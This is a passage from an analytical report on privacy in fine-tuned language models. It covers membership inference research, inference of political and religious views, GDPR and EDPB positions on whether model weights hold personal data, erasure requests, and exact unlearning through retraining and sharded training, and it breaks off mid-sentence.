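The number of passes through the data matters too. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models from scratch to run one of the strongest known tests. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The AUC was 0.620 for a small model trained once on its whole dataset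 and 0.744 for the same kind of model trained twice on half the data. Fine-tuning often involves several passes, so developers should expect more detectable traces than these pretraining results suggest.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well the membership test worked on an example and whether somebody could extract that example from the model. Noor and colleagues similarly had difficulty predicting which planted details a model would reproduce. A developer who has tested for extraction therefore still has to test for membership.

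### What a positive result means

Suppose the political party trained its chatbot on emails from 1,000 members. An opponent has those emails, along with emails from 9,000 other people, and runs a test that detects 10% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test flags 100 members and 90 other people, so about 53% of the people flagged are members, compared with 10% of the full 10,000 (all figures are illustrative).

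The opponent has missed 900 members but has a list on which more than half the names are right. The 90 people listed by mistake may also be treated as party members, and they can't easily prove otherwise.

The result depends heavily on how common members were among the candidates to begin with:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

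In this example, a flag multiplies the odds by ten. If the training data had come from a congregation of 20 people, the same test on 10,000 candidates would correctly flag two of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, so only 2% of the flags would be right. The test is nearly useless for finding a small group's members in a crowd. But a tester who already thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person belonged would be 91% sure after a flag. Members of small groups are therefore mainly at risk from people who already suspect them.

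### Membership tests on preference data

For preference data, a tester can check how much training raised the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tried this on models trained with DPO and with an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains the chatbot on a reward model's scores, never directly on people's choices. For Mistral-7B and a dataset of Stack Exchange questions and answers, the AUC was 0.93 with DPO and 0.52 with PPO. Both methods produced useful chatbots, and the PPO model's replies earned somewhat higher reward scores.

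These results may not apply to value data, because the preferences on Stack Exchange were votes for the more helpful answer. On film reviews, where the model only had to learn to prefer positive ones, the AUC for Mistral-7B with DPO was just 0.56. The researchers suspect that easy tasks leave fewer traces because the model can do them without memorizing examples. They didn't report detection rates at low false-positive rates, so it is unclear how many people a tester could identify with confidence.

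*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a later experiment on DPO using conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. It reports that fine-tuning with differential privacy did not sufficiently protect against membership tests, while training on synthetic preferences brought the tests close to random guessing.

Sometimes the tester already knows the prompt and both replies and wants to know only which reply the person chose. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of DPO designed to protect against this kind of tester. A company that publishes its prompts and replies but keeps the choices secret should consider this risk before releasing a model trained on this data.

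### The objection that many tests were flawed

Critics of this research argue that many published tests detected differences between texts rather than traces of training. A widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple program that only counted words, without access to the language model. It detected 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best membership test on that benchmark. The program had presumably learned to tell older articles from newer ones.

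*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) identifies two causes besides dates: small differences in how researchers collect the two sets, and unusual texts that remain easy to tell apart even when the sets match on average. *SoK* (2024) reports strong differences in all six datasets it examined, which researchers had assembled after the models' release. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports the same flaw in most of the newer benchmarks it checked.

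Wang and colleagues built a cleaner comparison using models whose developers had published the shuffled order of the training data and copies saved during training. They took one saved copy and treated the texts it had already processed as members and the later texts as non-members. Because the order was random, the two sets should not differ in any other way. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, none of the six tests they tried did significantly better than chance.

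The objection is convincing for pretrained models but much weaker for the fine-tuning results. Chen et al. and Ilić et al. did their own fine-tuning and held back other texts from the same sources for comparison. The gap between 82.6% and 1.5% for GPT-2 also suggests that the test detected real traces of training. If the only difference between members and non-members were their wording, the test should probably have distinguished them after both kinds of training.

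*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can know a membership test's false-positive rate without texts that could equally well have been in the training data but were not. Outsiders rarely have such texts. Participants can therefore plausibly deny a positive result, which gives them some protection. But a participant who suspects a company of training on their answers can't prove it with a membership test alone.

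### Inferring views from ordinary text

A model can infer a person's attributes without having been trained on their data. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could guess personal details from people's Reddit posts. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that both collect a pseudonymous user's public posts and build a detailed profile from them.

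The best recent evidence on politics comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from what they had written online. The sample included 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been popular in a conservative or a Democratic community. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's guesses that are right with the share of each party's members it finds. Random guessing scores 0.5.

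| Texts | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One user's texts on topics other than politics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One user's texts on politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Individual texts revealed little, but combining a user's texts revealed much more, especially when the researchers relied on the guesses with the highest reported confidence. Debate.org posts about religion, with a score of 0.742, were almost as informative as posts about politics, while posts about sport and music were less informative. On single texts, an ordinary language model with no special training did slightly better than older kinds of software trained specifically for this task, which scored at most 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.579 on Reddit.

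The Reddit figures probably overstate the risk for most people, because users who are popular in a partisan community are easier to classify than people with mixed or weak views. But newer models may well be more accurate than GPT-4o.

The evidence on religion is weaker. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), 212 people in India donated their ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories and reported their religion. The researchers removed chat messages that stated a person's religion outright, then asked an open model to guess each person's religion from the rest. The F1 score, weighted by the size of each religious group, was 0.71 for ChatGPT messages and 0.83 for YouTube searches.

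The researchers give no baseline for religion, so those scores may be less impressive than they sound. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the same was true of the participants, a program that answered "Hindu" every time would also have scored 0.71, so the chats may have added little or nothing to what anyone could guess. YouTube searches seem to have revealed more, but many were for prayers or scripture, which make a person's religion easy to infer. Voting was harder to guess, with a best score of 0.52 for a choice between the ruling party, the main opposition and any other party.

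The errors were also systematic. In a larger group of 1,057 users from four countries, the model mistook half of the women for men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella conclude that a model exposes people who fit its stereotypes and misrepresents those who don't. A model could make the same kind of error about someone who dissents from their own religious group.

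### The person who was never in the data

Suppose participant 417's cousin applies for a job at a care home. The manager enters the cousin's age, region and religion into the fine-tuned model that the researchers released and asks about euthanasia. The model gives a 60% probability that the cousin opposes it, compared with 45% from the base model. The extra 15 percentage points come from training on the study's participants, mostly 417 and the other 19 members of the religious group, and not from the cousin. All figures are illustrative.

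A membership test could wrongly count this kind of guess as evidence of training. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) presents a test for whether a model has trained on information about a named person. The test uses only the model's written replies to questions modelled on police interview techniques, and it reached an AUC of up to 0.97 for people. But its theory assumes that a model never produces true facts about somebody who was absent from its training data. That assumption is reasonable for a home address, which is hard to guess, but it doesn't hold for beliefs, because people in the same religious group often share them.

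A model can learn what a group believes without seeing individual answers. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, fine-tuned a model on average answers from different regions in the World Values Survey. They found that an attacker with the model's weights could work out with high probability which region a given record came from. One respondent barely affects a regional average, so the attack must have relied mainly on what people in each region have in common.

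People disagree about whether the cousin has suffered a privacy harm. The cousin may lose the job no matter how the manager arrived at the guess, and had no chance to refuse, because other people's consent was enough to train the model. The risk is greatest in small groups whose members mostly agree, since a guess about one of them is then usually right.

The opposing argument is common in work on differential privacy. An insurer can use a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer to infer something about every smoker, including those who did not take part. If that inference violated the smokers' privacy, hardly anyone could do research on people, and the cousin could veto what 417 and the others say about their own beliefs. The privacy guarantee that Jiang and colleagues propose reflects this view. It limits how much training on a person's choice can change what an observer believes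 about that choice. It does not limit what the observer could have guessed anyway, so by that measure the cousin has lost no privacy.

The second argument is right that the researchers betrayed no confidence by training the model, since the cousin told them nothing in confidence. But it doesn't excuse the manager, who used a statistic about a group to decide whether to hire one person. Most of the harm happens at that point. The researchers are still partly responsible, because they designed the model to predict a person's views from their profile and released it to anyone who wanted it.

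### Whether the guess is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it does not require the information to come from that person. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. The court said that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The manager's result relates to the cousin through its purpose, because the manager obtained it to assess the cousin.

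The same output would not be personal data in every situation. If a student enters the same age, region and religion to learn how such people tend to answer, the result describes a type of person, unless the profile is so specific that it fits only one person. Developers will therefore find it hard to tell in advance which of a model's outputs are personal data, and they can reasonably argue that they cannot treat every output as personal data.

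The GDPR offers more protection against inferences about religious and political views than Zaman and Garimella suggest. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, they write that laws like the GDPR offer virtually no protection against inferred data. But the CJEU's Facebook ruling applied the prohibition on processing special-category data even to incorrect information, so a care home that records the cousin's supposed view on euthanasia would probably need both a legal basis and an exception to that prohibition. The main difficulty is practical, because the cousin is unlikely ever to learn that the manager used the model.

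### What accuracy would require

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose the controller uses it for, and gives people a right to have errors corrected. If the cousin actually supports euthanasia, a note in the file that the cousin opposes it is false. But if the note says only that a model estimated a 60% probability that the cousin opposes it, the note correctly describes the estimate, so the care home could argue that there is nothing to correct. However, if the manager turns the cousin down because of the estimate, the manager is treating it as a fact and should have to meet the accuracy standard for facts.

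At the very least, a controller should label an inferred view as a guess, record where it came from and check how often such guesses are wrong. An overall error rate isn't enough, because a model may be accurate for most members of a group and consistently wrong about the members who disagree with the majority.

To show that the guess is wrong, the cousin may also have to tell the care home what they really believe, which they might have wanted to keep private. A controller that tries to improve its guesses will also want more data on people's beliefs. When the guess concerns a protected view and the decision doesn't depend on it, it is better not to guess. There are exceptions, such as a pollster who needs to estimate how a region will vote, but the pollster has no reason to attach the estimate to a named person.

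### Why deletion would not prevent the guess

If the researchers deleted 417's 60 answers and retrained the model, the estimate for the cousin might fall from 60% to 59%. If they left out the answers of all 20 members of the group, it might fall to about 45%, close to the base model's figure (these figures are also illustrative). But the other 19 members haven't asked for their answers to be removed, and removing them would make the model worse at representing the group. Even then, the base model would contain what it learned about the religion from public text.

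Unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen data without full retraining, has the same limit, because the cousin has no training data in the study to delete. The cousin can ask the care home to erase the guess from their file, but the manager could generate it again in a few seconds.

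## Whether model weights hold personal data and what an erasure request must reach

After participant 417 withdraws consent, the researchers in the invented study have to delete the participant's 60 answers from their table. Whether they must also do something about the model depends on whether its weights are personal data. If the weights are not personal data, the erasure request covers only the dataset, and the university can keep using and distributing the model. If they are, the university processes 417's data whenever it stores, copies or runs the model, and 417 has withdrawn consent for that processing.

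### The case that weights hold no personal data

The best-known argument for limiting erasure to the training dataset comes from *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority. It explains that a model splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns, roughly, that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts. The paper argues that neither the name nor the sentence is stored in the model, which generates its output anew each time.

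Personal data has to relate to a person. The authority reviewed the CJEU's rulings on IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, and found that the information in each case pointed to a particular person or something they owned. It sees no such link in word fragments or in numbers that record how they go together. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that draws on personal data without containing any.

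The authority accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, but doubts that this makes the weights personal data. It argues that a match could be a coincidence, and that checking it requires the original training data. Under CJEU case law, a way of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and the authority thinks attacks on models could meet both conditions. One experimental attack reportedly cost only $200, but the authority says this covered the queries and not the expertise, the time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

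On this view, people can ask a company to correct or erase what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but they have no rights over the model itself. A company can also lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on personal data still needs a legal basis for the training and must be able to honour people's rights during it.

The argument about fragments would also imply that a diary reveals nothing about its owner, because its individual letters reveal nothing, but their arrangement does. The authority is right that no key restores a model's whole training set, as a key restores an encrypted file, but that doesn't help a person whose answers do appear in the model's output. The comparison with statistics is better, because most of what a model learns from 1,000 people is a summary. But a summary can also reveal individuals' answers if everyone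 in a group gave the same one.

The argument about effort fits a large commercial chatbot much better than the invented study. Someone who downloads the study's model faces no safeguards, and 417's sister can check an answer against what she knows about 417, without nine terabytes of text. Small fine-tuned models have also reproduced planted email addresses repeated a few times in their training data, when prompted with only the text that preceded them.

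Not all German regulators agreed with Hamburg. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* describes an October 2024 paper in which that state's authority accepted that a person may be identifiable from numerical data. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model holds personal data depends on how likely someone is to enter the right prompt in a given application. That is fairly likely in the invented study, because the prompt consists of a profile that 417's acquaintances know and a survey question that anyone can look up.

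### The EDPB's reply

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB to settle the matter, and the board answered in December 2024. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board reasons that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though it no longer looks like the original. It treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two things are both insignificantly likely:

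- that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- that somebody obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from a model. They must therefore assess each model separately, and may expect much more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

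Both likelihoods must be insignificant for "any data subject", so a low average is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that training on a participant's answers makes the model on average 1 percentage point more likely to give them, but 35 points more likely to give one of participant 417's answers. The model may fail the test because of participant 417, even though the average increase is small.

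The burden of proof is on the controller. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Tests showing that a model resists known attacks don't show that it would resist others. Developers can fairly complain that they can never finish proving a negative, and that the board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Still, the board's approach is better than Hamburg's because it depends on what people can extract from a model rather than how the model stores it.

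Hamburg's point about illegal attacks has also become weaker. In its July draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, except where there is concrete evidence that a ban doesn't deter them. It doesn't count a contract clause as a legal ban, so the researchers could not make their model anonymous just by adding a licence term that forbids users to look for participants' answers. The board also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. The consultation ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final text may differ.

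Opinion 28/2024 expressly leaves special-category data out of its analysis, apart from a brief reminder of Article 9. Its anonymity test still applies to data about beliefs, because special-category data is a kind of personal data. But its passages on when developers can rely on legitimate interests do not show that anyone may train on religious or political views. If a model retains 417's religion, whoever runs it also needs an Article 9 exception for retaining it.

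### A model of one person and a model of a thousand

The EDPB considers some models to be personal data by design, such as a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice, or any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training.

A model built to answer as one person would is very close to the voice example. Suppose the researchers trained a separate adapter on 417's 60 answers so that it would answer new moral questions as 417 would. Its only purpose would be to reproduce 417's outlook, and it would relate to 417 even where its answers were wrong. The university would have to delete the adapter on request, just like the table rows. The ten learned vectors that *PRISM-X* held for each participant probably also relate to that participant, at least while somebody can link them to a name.

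The model in the invented study is trained on the answers of 1,000 people to predict how people in general would answer. The board recognises that developers often design models to make inferences about people outside the training data, and it wants regulators to apply the two-part test to such models. But the researchers trained this one to output the answer that a participant with a given profile gave. If only participant 417 has a particular combination of age, region and religion, prompting the model with that profile is effectively a request for 417's answers.

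The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation include a test for whether an inference about a person comes from that person's own data. The tester compares what somebody could infer from data produced with the person's records and from data produced without them. If the inference works equally well either way, it comes from the population at large. In the guidelines' example, a bank uses anonymised loan records to predict that a new applicant won't repay. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the loan records are not. By the same logic, the released model is not personal data about 417's cousin, although the care home manager's note about the cousin is.

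The comparison is essentially the counterfactual measure of memorization. One way to express the result is as a ratio of odds, where p is the probability that the model gives 417's actual answer:

$$\frac{p_{\text{with}}/(1-p_{\text{with}})}{p_{\text{without}}/(1-p_{\text{without}})}$$

The illustrative probabilities for the euthanasia question were 70% and 62%, an odds ratio of about 1.4. Both models lead to the same guess, so this answer probably comes from what the group has in common. For the question on which 417 disagrees with the group, the probabilities were 40% and 5%, an odds ratio of almost 13.

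Even then, the model gives 417's real answer only 40% of the time, so a stranger would guess wrongly. But a neighbour who knows that members of the group almost never give that answer might notice that 40% is unusually high and suspect the truth. The board wants controllers to consider what people such as neighbours, friends and colleagues know.

The draft has no threshold between 1.4 and 13. Under its strict rule for mixed cases, a dataset is anonymous only if everybody in it is protected. If the parts can't be treated separately, the whole set counts as containing personal data. Nobody can cut one participant out of shared weights, so if the rule also applies to models, a single dissenter could bring the whole model under the GDPR.

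### The SRB ruling, California and copyright

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *EDPS v SRB* nine months after the opinion. According to its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names, without having told the commenters that it would.

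Part of the ruling weakens Hamburg's argument that weights don't "relate" to anyone, because the court held that an opinion relates to its author without any need to examine its content, purpose or effect. A model that retains 417's view on euthanasia therefore retains something that relates to 417. Someone must still show that the model retains that view, since the court considered written comments and not probabilities.

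The court's finding that pseudonymised data need not be personal for every recipient helps developers. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) calls this a relative approach to data protection law. The same weights could be personal data for the university, which has the list of names, and anonymous for a company that has never heard of 417. The finding helps less with a public release. The EDPB considers data personal for a transfer if it is likely to reach someone who can identify the person, and an unlimited number of downloaders may include 417's neighbours.

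The court also held that the duty to inform people is part of the controller's relationship with them, so it depends on what the controller knew when it collected the data. The SRB should have told the authors about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them. Erasure is part of the same relationship, so it would be consistent to judge an erasure request to the university from the university's perspective too, but the court has not ruled on that.

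Since January 2025, California's Consumer Privacy Act has listed AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" among the formats in which such information can exist. The legislature avoided the dispute about storage by focusing, like the EDPB's test, on whether the information can come out. The right to deletion is narrower. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so it would not reach a guess about the cousin. The act also generally does not apply to universities.

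Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics of well-known German songs, and the court held that the model's weights contained copies of them, even if only as probabilities. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs used in training. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December the London judge allowed Getty to take the point to the Court of Appeal. The cases differ partly in their evidence, since OpenAI's model reproduced the lyrics nearly word for word. Both are a limited guide to how the law should treat data about beliefs, because copyright protects the wording of a text, and a model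 can reveal someone's faith without repeating anything they wrote.

### How an erasure request works

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure only on certain grounds. 417's ground is withdrawn consent, which requires the university, as controller, to erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so training the model remains lawful. But if the weights contain 417's data, storing and distributing them is new processing, and the withdrawal covers that.

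The university might also try to replace consent with another legal ground, such as its public task. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB called it fundamentally unfair to tell people that processing rests on their consent while relying on something else. A university that wants to keep participants' data after they withdraw should say so on the consent form, and it will then probably recruit fewer members of small religious groups.

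Consent is irrelevant if a company relies on legitimate interests to train a model. The person then has to use the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which depends on how their reasons compare with the company's. Someone who could lose their job if their religion became known has a strong reason. A company that considers one person's data trivial among millions will also struggle to explain why its need for that data is compelling.

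If the company never had a valid legal basis or exception, the person can demand erasure because the processing was unlawful, without giving personal reasons. A regulator can also order erasure on its own initiative. The unlawfulness can also affect other companies that deploy the model, and in Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB expects them to check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. But the board accepts that unlawful training does not affect later use if the developer has really made the model anonymous, which gives developers a strong incentive to claim anonymity.

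The controller has one month to respond. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many requests, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If 417 writes to the university on 1 March, the university must respond by 1 April, or by 1 June if it extends the deadline. That is enough time to delete 60 rows and probably to retrain a small model, but not to repeat a training run that took a large developer half a year.

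After erasing the data, the controller must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others who are processing it. In *Proximus* (2022), the CJEU applied these duties to a Belgian directory publisher after another telephone company's subscriber asked it to stop listing him. Proximus had to inform the other directory publishers it had given his details to, and take reasonable steps to inform search engines. For the invented study, such steps might include a notice on the download page and a message to everybody who registered to download the model. The researchers have to ask others to delete their copies, but can't ensure that they do.

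Researchers can refuse erasure if it would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. Participant 417's answers are 0.1% of the data in a study of 1,000 people, so erasing them would hardly affect it. The researchers could object that nobody can check their published results without the original data, but a note that one participant withdrew would usually solve that. They would have a much stronger case if ten of the 20 members of the religious group withdrew, because the predictions for that group might become useless. The exception therefore applies most strongly to members of small groups, who may need erasure most.

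The controller also has to find the person's data. Under Article 11, it need not keep extra information just to identify people, and if it can show that it can't identify someone, the right to erasure does not apply unless that person supplies the information needed to identify them. According to *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, a summary of consultation responses by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, technology trade bodies have raised this article on behalf of developers. Their argument is reasonable for scraped text. Separating chats from user IDs, as Anthropic says it does, protects users but makes it harder to find one user's chats later.

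The argument does not help the university, because it has a list of names. Even if it had destroyed the list, participant 417 could supply that number or repeat enough answers to single out the right row. Article 11 is about identifying people, not locating their data in a file, so it does not matter that nobody can say which weights hold 417's data. The researchers need 417's answers to test whether the model retains them, so they should run the test before they delete the rows.

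### What erasure might have to reach

By the time 417 writes to the university, the 60 answers have left traces in many places. The table lists these places and the duty that probably applies to each.

| What exists | How it involves 417 | What the university probably has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers and backups | State 417's views directly | Delete them |
| Training examples | Repeat each answer together with 417's profile | Delete them |
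| Derived scores | Summarise the answers, for instance as a position on a religious-to-secular scale | Delete them if anyone can link them to 417 |
| Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training | May retain the answers processed up to that point | Treat each one like the finished model |
| The adapter or finished model | Combines the effect of all 1,000 participants | Act if it fails the EDPB's test for 417 |
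| Released copies | Same content, under other people's control | Notify known recipients and take reasonable steps to reach the rest |
| Saved outputs | May state a view and attribute it to 417 | Delete those that relate to 417 |

Controllers can easily forget the checkpoints. A team often saves several during a training run, and a later one may have memorized more than the released version. If someone has merged an adapter into the base model, deleting the adapter file leaves the merged copy unchanged. A company could also have trained a second model on the outputs of the first. That model never processed 417's answers, but it may have learned some of them indirectly, and the university may not know it exists.

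### What regulators accept today

In its 2025 recommendations on AI, the CNIL treats a model that has memorized personal data as subject to the GDPR and prefers retraining when someone successfully exercises their rights. Developers may collect requests and handle them together in periodic retraining. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts other measures, such as output filters, if the developer can show that they work. It prefers general filters against personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained. It also recommends that developers distribute updated versions and require users to stop using old ones, for instance through the licence.

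In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB mentions unlearning and output filters only as extra safeguards that can help a developer justify relying on legitimate interests. It does not say that either satisfies Article 17. It also suggests that developers let people report memorized data and explain how to reproduce it, so that the developer can look for a suitable unlearning technique. For unlawful training, the board describes remedies ranging from a fine or a temporary limit on processing to deletion of part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. A regulator must choose a proportionate remedy based on the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

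American regulators have ordered companies to delete models. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data it had deceptively collected from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from it. The company had used such data to predict people's personalities for political campaigns. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models trained on its users' photos, and in 2022 the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app, had to delete algorithms trained on children's data.

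All three FTC orders responded to deception or unlawful collection. The university collected 417's answers lawfully, so a regulator would find it hard to justify ordering the deletion of a model based on 1,000 people's answers because one of them changed their mind. The orders show that regulators can require a model to be deleted, and companies that train on people's beliefs without a valid exception should take that possibility seriously.

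In October 2026 the UK regulator, the ICO, announced the results of its review of model developers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten companies changed how they handle personal data after the ICO's scrutiny. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and their promises include better ways for people to exercise their rights, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026). But the ICO accepts that removing somebody's details from a trained model remains an open problem. It had already asked developers for practical solutions and received no verifiable evidence of any, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response*.

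### Whether blocking an answer counts as erasure

Companies often prefer blocking certain outputs to changing the model. *Generative AI and data protection* mentions a complaint that noyb filed in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave false information about a person and OpenAI did not correct it. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the complainant, but not the false detail alone.

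The best argument for accepting blocking in response to an erasure request is the comparison with search engines. The CJEU lets Google keep a page in its index as long as the page no longer appears in searches for the person's name. Blocking a chatbot's answers about a person looks much the same. The Council has also proposed keeping sensitive data out of outputs as a fallback when a company cannot delete it.

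The text of the GDPR suggests that hiding data is not the same as erasing it. Article 18 gives people a separate right to have their data restricted, so that the controller keeps the data but limits what it does with it. People can choose restriction instead of erasure, for example if they need the data as evidence. They would have no reason to choose between the two if hiding data already counted as erasure.

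The search-engine cases also depended on weighing the individual's rights against the public's freedom of information, and the public has no comparable interest in what a private survey participant believes. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that the EDPB extends the search-engine approach only to data that a developer did not intend to collect. Here, the researchers asked 417 about religion on purpose.

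Blocking would also work badly in the invented study. Nobody types 417's name into the model, so a filter would have to block the profile of age, region and religion. It would then refuse to answer for everyone else who fits that profile, and the refusal could suggest that one of them had complained. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. Even on a company's own servers, as the EDPB points out, measures applied to outputs may do nothing to stop direct extraction from the model. Blocking can be a useful emergency measure while the company works on removal, and it may eventually be enough for incidental data. But it should not count as erasure for data that a developer collected to teach a model people's values.

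### What a technical method has to achieve

Erasure does not require the model to stop guessing correctly about 417, since other people's data would still support many of the same guesses. Retraining the model without 417's answers therefore clearly satisfies the part of the request that covers the model. A less thorough change might also be enough if it makes the likelihood of recovering 417's data insignificant. Austria's data protection authority accepted in 2018 that a company can erase data by making it anonymous, and the same reasoning could apply to a model.

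A method for removing a person's views from a fine-tuned model should therefore meet these demands:

- **Completeness:** It removes the effect of everything the person contributed. For 417, that means all 60 answers and the profile in each prompt, not just an answer that somebody managed to extract.
- **Individual protection:** It works for the person who asked, even if they disagree with their group. A low average risk is not enough.
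- **Resistance:** It protects the person against somebody who has the weights, if the controller has released them or plans to.
- **Reach:** It covers every checkpoint and copy that the controller keeps, and produces a replacement that recipients can use.
- **Speed:** It takes no more than three months, and the controller can afford to repeat it for the next person.
- **Proof:** The controller can show a regulator that it worked, without keeping the person's answers indefinitely.
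- **Fairness to others:** It does not expose the remaining participants or make the model much worse for the group that the person belonged to.

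## Exact removal by retraining, sharding and separate adapters

Exact unlearning gives a developer the kind of model that training without the deleted data would have produced. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The definition therefore compares all the models a procedure could produce and how likely each one is. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require the two distributions to be identical:

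$$P\big(U(A(D), D_u) = \theta\big) = P\big(A(D \setminus D_u) = \theta\big) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here D is the full dataset, D_u is everything the person contributed, A is the training procedure, U is the removal procedure and θ is one possible set of weights.

Nobody can confirm this equality by prompting the finished model, because agreement on a finite set of prompts is not enough, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. A correctly retrained model might even, by chance, give one of participant 417's answers more often than the old model did. Comparing weights can't confirm it either, since training on the same data can produce different weights. The university therefore has to prove exact removal by documenting how it trained the new model.

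### Repeating the fine-tuning

The simplest exact method is to delete the person's data and train again. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, describes this as requiring too much computation to be practical for models with billions of weights. That is true of pretraining but not of most fine-tuning, where the base model stays fixed and the added dataset is small. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with over a billion weights in 29 minutes on one graphics processor, making five passes through 4,000 examples. At that rate, three passes through the invented study's 60,000 answers would take a little over four hours. A model ten times as large might need two days.

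The researchers delete person 417's 60 answers, rebuild the training examples, go back to the base model and train a new adapter on the other 59,940 answers. They can't start from a checkpoint trained on any of the deleted answers.

Retraining removes most verbatim memorization. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave a fine-tuned Llama model the first half of passages from its training data, and it completed 38.4% of them exactly. When retrained without those passages, it completed 1.3%.

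Repeating the whole run for every request soon becomes wasteful. The university legally has at least a month to respond to each request, so it can collect the requests that arrive in that time and retrain once for all of them.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It limits how much of the system one person's data can affect. In the invented study, it would work as follows:

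1. The researchers divide the 1,000 participants at random into 20 shards of 50 people.
2. They train a separate adapter on each shard, without passing any information between them.
3. Within each shard, they add the data in slices and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, they run all 20 adapters and average the probabilities or take a majority vote.
5. When 417 withdraws, they retrain only the adapter for 417's shard, starting from the last weights saved before 417's slice.

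Without the savings from slicing, one request means retraining on 49 people's answers, about 5% of the data. If 20 people withdraw and their shards are random, the expected number of affected shards is

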